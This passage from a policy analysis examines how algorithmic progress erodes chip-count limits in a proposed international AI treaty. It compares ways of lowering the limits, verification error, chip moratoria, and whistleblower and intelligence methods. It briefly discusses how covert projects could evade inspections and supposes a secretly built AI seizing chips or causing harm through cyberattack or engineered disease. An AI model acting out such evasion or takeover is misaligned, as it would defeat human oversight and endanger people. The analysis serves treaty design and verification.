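Better methods lower the significant quantity, so a tolerance that was safe at signing eventually allows a violator a significant quantity of compute. The parties could leave the tolerance alone and accept that the agreement will eventually stop working, or start with a tolerance low enough to last. They could also agree in advance on dates for lowering the tolerance, or tie it to a measure of algorithmic efficiency. The choice depends on how fast the significant quantity falls and how many small clusters inspectors can find.

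### The limit of sixteen chips

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues contains three limits that better algorithms would make too loose. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring above 10^22 FLOP, and make states register every cluster larger than 16 H100e. The cluster limit works like a tolerance for a single site, since nobody has to declare a smaller one.

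Sixteen H100s running for a year at 40% utilisation perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifth of the banned amount. At g = 3, this fivefold margin lasts about a year and a half. A one-year run that starts then produces as capable a model as a run of 10^24 FLOP with the methods of signing day. To prevent this, the parties have to keep the limit below

80 / g^t

Here t is the number of years since signing, and 80 is the number of H100s that perform 10^24 FLOP in a year. The highest safe limits, in H100e, are:

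| Years after signing | g = 10 | g = 3 | g = 2 | g = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 8 | 27 | 40 | 67 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 8.9 | 20 | 56 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 3.0 | 10 | 46 |
| 4 | below 0.01 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 39 |
| 5 | below 0.01 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 32 |
| Time until a limit of 16 is too high | 8 months | 18 months | 2.3 years | 8.8 years |

At g = 3, the parties could keep the limit at 16 chips for the first year. They would have to cut it to 8 for the second year and 2 for the third, and it would fall below one chip during the fourth.

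These figures rest on assumptions that favor the draft. If chips run at the faster speed that Scher and colleagues assume, sixteen H100s perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, and the margin lasts less than eight months at g = 3. A violator who trains for two years instead of one needs half as many chips, which halves every limit in the table. At g = 3, a limit of 16 is then too high after about 10 months instead of 18. A single discovery as large as the transformer, which cut the compute requirement about sevenfold, would eliminate the whole margin at once.

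Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the limit may have to come down, for example to 8 H100e. An earlier version of the treaty, published with *If Anyone Builds It*, also sets the limit at 16 but notes that this is twice the level the book describes as clearly safe. Starting at 8 instead of 16 would gain less than eight months at g = 3, or almost four years at g = 1.2.

Finding the clusters takes time as well. The draft gives states 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100e. However, its appendix on locating chips expects the work to take much longer:

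| Cluster size | When the appendix expects registration |
|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e or more | Day 1 |
| 1,000 H100e | Day 10 |
| 100 H100e | Day 100 |
| 16 H100e | Year 2 |
| 1 H100e | Never |

By the time the authorities have found the clusters of 16 H100e, the limit at g = 3 should already be below 9. Two years later it should be about 1, and the appendix lists no useful method for detecting a cluster that small. Satellite images are only somewhat useful for clusters of 1,000 and don't help with clusters of 100. For clusters of 16, foreign inspectors would rely mainly on sales records, whistleblowers and monitoring of the black market.

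A lower limit also affects more people. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Two cost about $60,000, which a small company or university laboratory can afford.

The limits on training would have to fall too. At g = 3, the ban would drop from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in a little over four years, eliminating the range in which the draft allows supervised training. Inspectors could easily enforce this at sites they already monitor, but the burden would fall on lawful developers.

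### Who can change the limits

The draft's technical body can propose changes to these limits, but the United States and China can each veto them, as they can changes to the research ban. An emergency change takes effect at once but lapses after 30 days unless both governments approve it. Emergency changes would work for the training limits, because inspectors are already at the affected sites. They would do little for the cluster limit, because nobody can find thousands of small clusters in 30 days.

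The technical body would learn when a limit needs changing by testing models trained in the monitored range. The parties would also hold a review conference every three years. Scher and colleagues chose three years rather than the five usual for the nuclear and biological weapons treaties because AI changes quickly, and they say the interval may need to be shorter still. Between conferences, the significant quantity would fall 27-fold at g = 3 and 1,000-fold at g = 10, but only 1.7-fold at g = 1.2.

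Scher and colleagues see the need for consensus as a strength because it makes the agreement hard to weaken, but this holds only while the right limit stays the same. When the significant quantity is falling, an unchanged limit gets weaker every year, and one government can block any change by refusing to agree. The version published with *If Anyone Builds It* would avoid this deadlock by having its 15-member council seek consensus for 24 hours and then decide by majority vote. But the United States or China might not join an agreement that lets other countries outvote it.

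The European Union has put an adjustable compute threshold into law. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the developer then has to evaluate the model and report serious incidents. As *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains, the European Commission can raise or lower this threshold without a new law, and the Act lists algorithmic improvements as a reason to do so. In the United States, a 2023 executive order gave the Secretary of Commerce a similar power to change a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order.

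The European arrangement shows that legislators can delegate this kind of decision, but it would be harder to copy in a treaty. The Commission regulates companies, which cannot veto its decisions. A badly chosen threshold also does less damage in Europe, where crossing it leads to extra scrutiny rather than a ban. And the Commission may come under pressure to raise the threshold, even though efficiency gains are a reason to lower it. As lawful training runs grow, more developers cross a fixed threshold and have to comply.

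A power to revise a number may go unused. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a study that found American federal agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a clear deadline, such as "at least every X years". This is modest evidence for putting dates in an agreement, even if the dates are only for reviews.

### Four rules compared

To see what each rule does when the parties misjudge g, suppose the significant quantity is 100,000 H100e at signing and inspectors can enforce any tolerance. The table shows how many years pass before the tolerance exceeds the significant quantity. The timetable halves the tolerance every year, and the index follows the true value of g with a one-year delay.

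| Rule | Tolerance at signing (H100e) | g = 1.2 | g = 2 | g = 3 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 40,000 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Fixed, but low from the start | 16,000 | 10 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Timetable | 40,000 | Never | Never | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| Index | 40,000 | Never | Never | 0.8 | 0.4 |

**A fixed tolerance** is the simplest rule. Negotiators choose it once, using an estimate of the significant quantity, and don't need to forecast g. Inspections don't have to get stricter, and the rate of false alarms stays the same. But the rule can fail without anyone noticing, because the accounts look just as good after the tolerance has become dangerous as they did before.

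The IAEA's significant quantities for nuclear material are based on weapon designs from the Second World War and have not changed in more than 40 years, according to Al Jazeera's *Iran nuclear deal*. Critics have wanted lower figures for much of that time. Cochran and Paine (1995) argued for them in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, written for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. A later paper, *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, calls the IAEA's figures "not technically valid or defensible" and repeats the proposal to cut them by a factor of about eight, which would reduce the figure for plutonium from 8 kg to 1 kg. Cochran told Al Jazeera that people have become better at making nuclear weapons since 1945, an improvement comparable to algorithmic progress in AI.

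The cost of inspections is a plausible reason to leave the figures unchanged. Roberts writes in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* that the IAEA already lacks the resources to meet its targets for timely detection at every facility, and that it is moving towards judging each state as a whole.

So an inspectorate can work for decades with a number that its critics consider eight times too high. This offers little reassurance for an AI agreement, because the disputed nuclear factor has stayed roughly constant, while a fixed AI tolerance would be off by another factor of eight every two years at g = 3. Scher and colleagues cite a 1974 treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons as a precedent for numerical caps. Unlike a cap in kilotons, which measure a fixed amount of energy, a cap in FLOP would permit more capability every year.

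**A low starting tolerance** builds the expected progress into the first number. If the agreement has to last D years, the tolerance at signing must be below

Q0 / g^D

Over a planned life of ten years, a significant quantity of 100,000 H100e shrinks to about 16,000 H100e at g = 1.2, 98 at g = 2, and fewer than two at g = 3. The rule is therefore realistic only if a ban keeps g close to 1.

The negotiators again decide only once, but they need a forecast of g for the whole life of the agreement, and small errors add up. If they plan for 1.2 and g turns out to be 1.4, the tolerance lasts about five and a half years instead of ten. The draft uses this approach for its ban on training. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the size of the leading models of 2025, partly to leave "a buffer against algorithmic progress". They note that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below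 its members' existing fleets and made them scrap dozens of warships.

The drawback is that inspectors face the strictest standard in the first months, when the registers are incomplete and owners are still moving their chips. Honest states are most likely to have unexplained gaps then, so false alarms would be common while the parties are deciding whether to trust the agreement.

**A timetable** spreads this burden out. The negotiators agree on the size and dates of the cuts, again based on a forecast, and the cuts take effect unless the parties agree to stop them. Under the draft's procedure, a government that benefits from a loose limit can keep it by vetoing any change, whereas with a timetable it would have to persuade its rival to cancel a cut.

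A timetable also spares governments from having to justify each cut. A government may know that training now takes less compute because its own secret programme found a better method, or because its spies learned of one elsewhere. If it has to argue for a lower limit, it may have to reveal what it knows. With a cut that everyone agreed on years earlier, no government has to reveal secrets or accuse another. Inspectors and chip owners can also prepare for it.

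If the forecast of g is wrong, the error grows each year by a factor of g divided by the forecast. With a forecast of 2 and a true g of 3, the tolerance loosens relative to the significant quantity by a factor of 1.5 a year, compared with 3 for a fixed tolerance. A forecast that is too high wastes inspections. If g is 1.2, a tolerance that halves every year is 13 times stricter than necessary after five years. The parties could slow the timetable at a review conference, which should be easier to agree on than a new cut because it would save both of them money.

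**An index** would avoid the need to forecast efficiency gains. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes proposals to state thresholds in *effective compute* for a particular year, such as "10^25 FLOP at 2023 efficiency". A technical body would measure how much efficiency had improved and lower the tolerance by the same factor, much as governments adjust pensions for inflation. In principle, inspectors would do no more work than the danger requires.

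In the comparison above, the index does no better than a fixed tolerance when g is 3 or 10, because the indexed tolerance is always a year out of date. It is safe only if the margin at signing is larger than one year's progress. A one-year delay is plausible because researchers need several new models to distinguish a trend from noise.

### Measuring efficiency under a ban

The larger problem with an index is that nobody agrees on how to calculate it. As *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out, someone has to choose a measure of performance first. Pretraining loss, benchmark scores and direct comparisons of equally capable models give central estimates for g of 2.7, 6 and 16. After two years, these rates would reduce a tolerance of 40,000 H100e to about 5,500, 1,100 or 160. Each government could pick the measure that suits it and defend that choice with published research.

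All of these estimates also depend on a steady supply of new models from competing developers, which an agreement that bans research would cut off. The draft allows monitored training runs to use only techniques on an approved list, so the models that the technical body tests would show very little progress, even if a covert project had made a lot. An index based on them would stay near 1, and the tolerance would hardly move. The index would therefore be least reliable when lawful research has stopped and one state continues in secret, which is the case that matters most.

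That state would have a strong incentive to hide its progress, because a low estimate of the rate would keep the tolerance loose. A government that wanted more access to its rival's facilities would have an incentive to exaggerate the rate, and neither could easily prove the other wrong.

An inspectorate could try to measure g itself. For example, it could employ a few researchers under supervision and ask them each year to train a fixed reference model with as little compute as possible. The result would be a lower bound, because a covert project might know methods that the team had not found. The work would also produce the knowledge that the ban is supposed to prevent, so the team would have to keep its methods secret and publish only the number, which the parties would have to trust.

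Other evidence could show that something has changed without measuring how much. The draft requires each country to set up a channel for reporting accidental discoveries, and the technical body would watch for new ways of getting better results from old models. Such evidence is a good reason to use the emergency procedure, but it is too irregular to base a formula on.

### When the tolerance falls faster than the error

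The comparison of the four rules assumed that inspectors could enforce any tolerance, but a lower tolerance helps only if their count is accurate enough to enforce it.

Suppose that a country's chip count has a random error with a standard deviation of 1,000 H100e. To meet the standard once used in nuclear safeguards, a 95% chance of detection with 5% false alarms, the significant quantity has to be at least 3,290 H100e and the tolerance has to be 1,645. If g is 3 and the count does not improve, the parties can keep the tolerance where it is, with false alarms staying at 5%, or cut it threefold each year:

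| Years | Significant quantity (H100e) | Chance of detection, fixed tolerance | Chance of detection, falling tolerance | False alarms, falling tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,290 | 95% | 95% | 5% |
| 1 | 1,097 | 29% | 71% | 29% |
| 2 | 366 | 10% | 57% | 43% |
| 3 | 122 | 6% | 52% | 48% |

Inspectors soon miss nearly every violation of this size if the tolerance stays fixed, but if it falls, they accuse honest countries almost as often as guilty ones, and after three years an alarm is hardly any evidence of a violation. Out of 100 honest countries, about 5 would face a false alarm in the first count and 43 two years later. To keep the original standard, inspectors would have to cut the count's error by two-thirds every year. At g = 1.2 the required cut is only about 17% a year, which seems possible if hidden chips wear out and informants come forward.

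The real situation is probably worse than this calculation suggests, because errors in a chip count tend to repeat from year to year instead of varying at random. Inspectors can count declared chips exactly, but they have to estimate the number of hidden ones, and counting again does not remove that uncertainty. If they overestimate a country's smuggled chips this year, they will probably do so again next year, and the same honest government will face the same accusation.

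Inspectors would normally settle such a case by visiting the suspected site. The draft allows at most 20 of these challenge inspections a year in any one country. Suppose 1,000 buildings in a country could hold a cluster above the limit, one of them does, and intelligence flags that building and 5% of the others. Inspectors then have about 51 buildings to check, so 20 visits give them a 39% chance of finding the cluster. If a lower limit raises the number of possible buildings to 10,000, the chance drops to 4%.

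The parties could raise the cap, but the Executive Council also has to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections on their own territory. Either country could refuse more easily when the evidence is weak, as it usually would be for a cluster of a few chips.

### Three inspections or seven

A similar disagreement helped prevent a full ban on nuclear tests. In early 1963, seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites. It asked for seven visits a year, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept and how much spying the inspections would allow, not results from seismology. The two sides never settled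 the difference, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

Opponents of a test ban also used real technical doubts. A country can muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Critics assumed this would be easy and concluded that no ban could be verified, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig such a cavity in secret. Daley expects the same dispute over compute thresholds, including over when better training methods have made a threshold obsolete. The published estimates of g vary enough to support both sides. An opponent of the agreement could cite a rate of 60, at which the limit of 16 chips fails in under five months, while a supporter could assume a successful ban and argue that the limit will last nearly nine years.

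Daley also describes how stricter standards can be self-defeating. Inspectors need more access to meet a higher standard, but that access reveals more about a country's laboratories and military computing, so the country restricts what it shares. Uncertainty then grows, and critics at home and abroad demand a still higher standard. A timetable that kept lowering the tolerance below what inspectors can detect would restart this cycle with every cut.

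This is the best argument against a schedule, but it applies only to cuts that take the tolerance below the error of the count. Above that level, a lower tolerance gives real protection with a modest increase in false alarms. The test-ban talks also provide an argument for a schedule. If inspection numbers are political judgments, it is better to set them once, when both governments want an agreement, than to renegotiate them every year while relations may be getting worse.

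### Where a timetable helps

If research continues without restriction, none of the four rules lasts long. At g = 10 the cluster limit would have to fall below one chip within two years, before inspectors had finished finding the clusters of 16. A timetable could still be a useful warning of this failure, but it would not prevent it.

Under an effective ban, the parties hardly need a timetable, because at g = 1.2 a conference every three years is frequent enough to keep up with efficiency gains. The larger risk is a one-time drop in the compute needed, caused by methods and models that already exist. If that drop is tenfold, the highest safe limit on signing day is 8 H100e instead of 80, and the draft's limit of 16 is too high from the start. Lowering the starting limit solves this problem better than a schedule does.

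A timetable is most useful between these cases, when governments slow research without stopping it and g is roughly 1.5 to 3. At g = 2, the parties could keep the cluster limit at 16 for two years, then lower it to 10, 5 and 2 over the next three years. The significant quantity would fall too fast for a three-year review, but inspectors might be able to keep up for a while.

The tolerance should stop tightening at the smallest quantity inspectors can detect, and resume only when tests show they can detect smaller ones. Daley recommends joint trials of what monitoring systems can find, with independent replication and published uncertainty ranges. In one such trial, each government could hide a few clusters of known size on its own territory and see how many the inspectors find. International experts did comparable work for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades, and an AI agreement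 would need results much sooner.

The parties should keep publishing the significant quantity even after the tolerance has stopped falling. Revising it requires no inspections and triggers no alarms, and the growing gap between it and the tolerance would show how much protection the chip count still gives. If the tolerance starts at 40,000 H100e and halves every year, it falls to the level of a 1,000 H100e inventory error after a little over five years. Both governments would therefore know on the day they sign roughly when they will need something other than a chip count, and could plan for it.

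## What could an agreement rely on once counting chips is not enough?

Once the significant quantity falls below the inventory error, a chip count can no longer rule out a violation. Governments could still set a deadline, stop chip production, monitor smaller machines or watch the people involved. All of these get harder as dangerous training needs less hardware. Barnett thinks governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

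### How far off is a single consumer GPU?

The world still looks some way from that point for training a new model from scratch. Suppose a good gaming card is a fifth as fast as an H100. At 40% utilisation, it performs about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP in a year, a quarter of the draft agreement's threshold for monitoring training runs. Scher and colleagues considered models trained at that threshold with 2025 methods innocuous. Even if g has been 10 since August 2025, a year's training on one card now matches only about 5 × 10^22 FLOP with that month's methods, less than a fiftieth of what DeepSeek-V3 used.

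The next table shows how many years of progress it would take before one card could complete a dangerous run in a year. The last row assumes that superintelligence needs 33,000 times the effective compute of a large run today.

| Size of the dangerous run with today's methods | g = 10 | g = 3 | g = 2 | g = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (the draft's limit) | 2.6 | 5.5 | 8.6 | 33 |
| 3 × 10^26 FLOP (100,000 H100s for 90 days) | 5.1 | 11 | 17 | 64 |
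| 10^31 FLOP | 9.6 | 20 | 32 | 121 |

These times may be underestimates, because a single card is also short of memory. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, and a gaming card holds a few dozen gigabytes. Nobody knows which row is right. Barnett warns that there is no clear point of no return, since developers cannot tell what a model will be able to do until they train it.

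The human brain offers a rough comparison. A participant in the online discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* assumes that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak speed of one H100. On that assumption, which could be wrong by orders of magnitude, 25 years of human learning take about 8 × 10^23 operations. An AI that learned as efficiently as a human would need more than 300 years to train on one gaming card, but only about four years on the 16 H100s that the draft leaves unmonitored. Small clusters are therefore likely to become dangerous well before single cards do.

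### Finishing before the count fails

Plan A treats the point at which counting chips stops working as a deadline. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander argues that the agreement has to be "trustless", meaning it holds even if each side expects the other to cheat. He thinks this becomes impossible once academic hardware can train a dangerous AI. So the United States and China would raise the permitted level of capability together in the early 2030s and stop in the mid-2030s, when AI matches the best human experts. They would keep these systems in guarded data centres and use them to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend.

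Around 2040, if the work succeeds, governments would give AI systems they trust the final say over things like nuclear weapons, while people kept control of ordinary policy. A coup or a secret attack would then fail because the AI would refuse to take part, so chip counting would no longer be the main protection.

Alexander's best argument for a deadline is that agreements between rivals rarely last. The START and New START nuclear arms treaties held for a few decades before New START was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and by his count the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If Plan A's agreement collapsed after fifty years with nothing done, the race would resume where it left off. A long delay also leaves people exposed to other dangers that AI might help protect against, such as engineered pandemics.

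The drawback is that governments have to build and use very capable AI before they know how to make it safe. They would depend on guards, monitoring and restricted networks to contain it. The schedule also leaves little room for delay. If 100,000 H100e is enough to be dangerous and g = 2, counting chips is enough for less than seven years, even with an inventory error of only 1,000 H100e.

The main objection is that a deadline doesn't make alignment easier. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. They would lift restrictions only under conditions such as a record of solving alignment problems over several years. If the research is late, leaders may have to choose between continuing with an agreement that a covert project could defeat and abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves. Alexander would let the trusted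 AI systems take until 2100 to prepare for superintelligence if they needed to, but only after the handover, which the deadline rushes.

### Stopping chip production

A moratorium on making AI chips would be much easier to verify than a ban on hidden training. Barnett and colleagues note that advanced chips come from a few dozen large, expensive and fragile factories. Rival governments could use satellite images and electricity use to check that a factory had shut down. Barnett and colleagues rate this, along with watching for new factories, as technically ready, but they say monitoring of consumer computers lacks even working prototypes.

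The decades of delay that they think a moratorium could bring depend on an early start. In mid-2025 they expected the world's AI compute to grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. Starting in 2030 instead of 2025 would therefore freeze a stock 100 times as large. Algorithmic progress would take two years to make up that difference at g = 10, but 25 years at g = 1.2.

One participant in the online discussion of *AI 2040* proposed going further and dismantling the supply chain. Governments would destroy many existing chips, the factories and the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and break up the teams that know how to build them. The participant estimated that rebuilding the supply chain and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to restore a broken agreement. Scher and colleagues also think rebuilding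 the infrastructure might take a decade or more. They left this option out of their draft because they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI and are optimistic that inspections can prevent a violation.

China's attempt to build its own EUV machine supports an estimate that building one takes about a decade. Another participant cited press reports that China began around 2019, had a prototype by 2025 and hoped to make working chips with it by 2028. Former engineers from ASML, the Dutch company that makes the existing machines, helped. A country rebuilding after a collapse would have fewer working suppliers, but it would know that the design works.

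Dismantling the chip factories would have a large economic cost. The participant who proposed it guessed that the stock market crash would be two to three times as large as the one Plan A would cause. The factories also make chips for phones and other products, so shutting them down would affect far more than AI.

One of Plan A's authors thought dismantling was plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but worried about hidden chips. A covert project with 100,000 GPUs would gain little while lawful companies had hundreds of millions, but it might gain a decisive advantage if nobody else had any. The participant replied that a secretly built AI would also have little to work with after dismantling. Under Plan A it could try to take over part of an enormous stock of chips and robots, whereas after dismantling it would have to build factories and weapons from scratch, which other countries would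 notice. This reply is persuasive if an AI needs industry to be dangerous, but not if it could do enough damage with a cyberattack or an engineered disease.

Continued research would undermine dismantling too. At g = 2, ten years of better methods would make each surviving chip as useful for training as about 1,000 chips today. Another participant pointed out that better chip designs would also speed up the race if the agreement collapsed, and suggested banning research on chip design.

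### How quickly hidden chips wear out

If nobody makes new chips, a covert project cannot replace those that fail. The figure of about five years in the *AI 2040* discussion is a guess, and there is little good evidence on how long chips last. Data centres often replace chips after a few years, partly because newer ones are better, so replacement dates are a poor guide to failure rates.

The next table shows how a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would shrink if half of the remaining chips failed every five years. The last three columns show how many chips would be needed to do the same work with today's methods.

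| Years | Chips still working | g = 1.1 | g = 1.2 | g = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50,000 | 81,000 | 124,000 | 1.6 million |
| 10 | 25,000 | 65,000 | 155,000 | 26 million |
| 20 | 6,250 | 42,000 | 240,000 | 6.6 billion |

The project's effective compute shrinks only if g is below about 1.15, or below 1.07 if half the chips last ten years instead of five. Wear therefore makes little difference unless a research ban is nearly complete.

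Governments can also excuse missing chips by claiming that the chips broke and were thrown away. To prevent this, the draft by Scher and colleagues counts a broken chip as working until inspectors certify its destruction.

### Monitoring smaller machines

As the significant quantity shrinks, inspectors could try to monitor smaller clusters. Barnett suggests lowering the size limit for unmonitored clusters or capping their memory. Internet providers could also look for the traffic patterns of a training run spread over many sites, though a skilled violator might disguise those patterns.

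A memory cap could also make it harder to run a dangerous model. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which is enough to hold the terabyte of weights in a top open model. Half that memory would hold them only if they were compressed. Barnett would also limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers, who could use the chips through cloud companies instead. A university could still use advanced chips, but in a large data centre where inspectors can count them.

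Supporters argue that rules like these would barely affect the public. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares Plan A's chip rules with American rules on addictive medicines. Under the medicine rules, factories and pharmacies have to register and accept inspections, while patients face paperwork and occasional shortages. The post's guess is that chip companies, which now have an average regulatory burden, would have a heavier one than about 95% of American industries, and that chip prices would rise by a few per cent.

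Plan A would initially leave phones and laptops alone, because training one frontier model on them would take 5% to 10% of the world's total. The largest successful training run spread over separate sites has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used AI chips rather than consumer devices. If consumer hardware were on course to double, which would happen in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, governments could tax it, cap it or require designs that cannot train AI.

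That trigger depends on how much consumer hardware exists, but better algorithms also make each device more useful. At g = 2, one year of progress has the same effect as doubling the world's consumer hardware. After ten years, a violator would need only 0.005% to 0.01% of today's phones and computers to train the same model. At g = 1.2, the share would still be about 1%. Linking so many devices would still be difficult, but the number needed would provide much less protection.

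Redesigned chips would take years to help because people would keep using their old devices. To cover those devices in the meantime, a government would have to monitor computers that people already own. Comparing the rules to a pharmacy's paperwork makes sense for companies and universities with a few dozen AI chips, but not for software that watches what people do on their home computers.

### Watching people and projects

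An agreement could rely on evidence from people, which does not depend on finding chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, concludes that whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence could each in principle verify compliance on their own if governments implemented them fully. These methods also need little new technology. Barnett and colleagues rate whistleblowing, espionage and tracking of key researchers as technically ready, although a method that is ready to use can still miss violations.

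The RAND paper says it is unclear how effective each of the three would be, and it only considers projects that use thousands of chips for months. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a project and how loyal they are. If each person independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 500 staff has a 99% chance of being reported that year, but one with 10 staff has only a 10% chance. A state would also pick people it trusts, and AI systems that do research would reduce the number it needs.

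Interviews have a similar weakness, because a few well-prepared people may be able to lie without being caught. Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse to take part. Intelligence agencies can investigate without another government's permission, but other countries may find it hard to check their evidence, so an agency that is sure of a violation may fail to convince the governments whose support it needs.

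*AI 2040* imagines that AI will make lie detectors reliable by 2037. One of its authors put the chance of this at about two in three if AI stops at the level of top human experts, and added that the case for Plan A doesn't depend on lie detectors. But without them, governments would have much less reason to be confident by 2040 that no covert project exists.

Even a good lie detector would flag many innocent people. Suppose that inspectors test 5,000 researchers, 10 of whom work on a secret project, and that the test catches 90% of liars and wrongly flags 5% of honest people. It would flag 9 of the 10 secret researchers and about 250 others. The results could help inspectors decide whom to investigate, but they would not prove guilt. The RAND paper also warns that governments could abuse lie detection.

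### What an inventory is still good for

An inventory that cannot rule out a covert project still limits how big it can be and how fast it can work. If at most 1,000 H100e are missing, a project using all of them can perform about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP a year. Suppose that a dangerous model needs 10^28 FLOP with today's methods. The project would then need 800 years if it started at once, so it would do better to wait for more efficient methods. If it receives every improvement immediately and starts at the best moment, the earliest it can finish, in years from now, is:

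| Largest possible hidden stock | g = 10 | g = 3 | g = 2 | g = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 1.7 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 7.6 |
| 10,000 H100e | 2.7 | 5.0 | 7.2 | 20 |
| 1,000 H100e | 3.7 | 7.1 | 11 | 33 |

The extra time gives whistleblowers and intelligence agencies more chances to expose the project. If they have a 15% chance of finding it each year and g is 2, a project with 100,000 H100e has a 53% chance of finishing undetected, compared with 18% for one with 1,000 H100e. The real difference is probably smaller because a small project is harder to find, and one waiting for better methods may have almost no staff.

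The AI Futures Project relies on this combination of size limits and detection. In its scenario, it estimates a less than 10% chance that a covert project both stays hidden and progresses fast enough to win, and concludes that a government would not find the attempt worthwhile. A reader objected that China might gain from signing and cheating even if its project failed, because the agreement would still slow the United States. If so, low odds of success would not be enough to deter China, and the penalty for being caught would have to be severe.

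The inventory also limits what a project can do after it succeeds. If each copy of its AI needs eight chips, 1,000 H100e can run 125 copies, whereas the 200 million H100e that Plan A assumes for 2029 could run 25 million. Most of those chips would be in known data centres with foreign inspectors. A government that had secretly built a dangerous AI would have to take over its own declared chips to run that many copies, and its rivals would probably notice.
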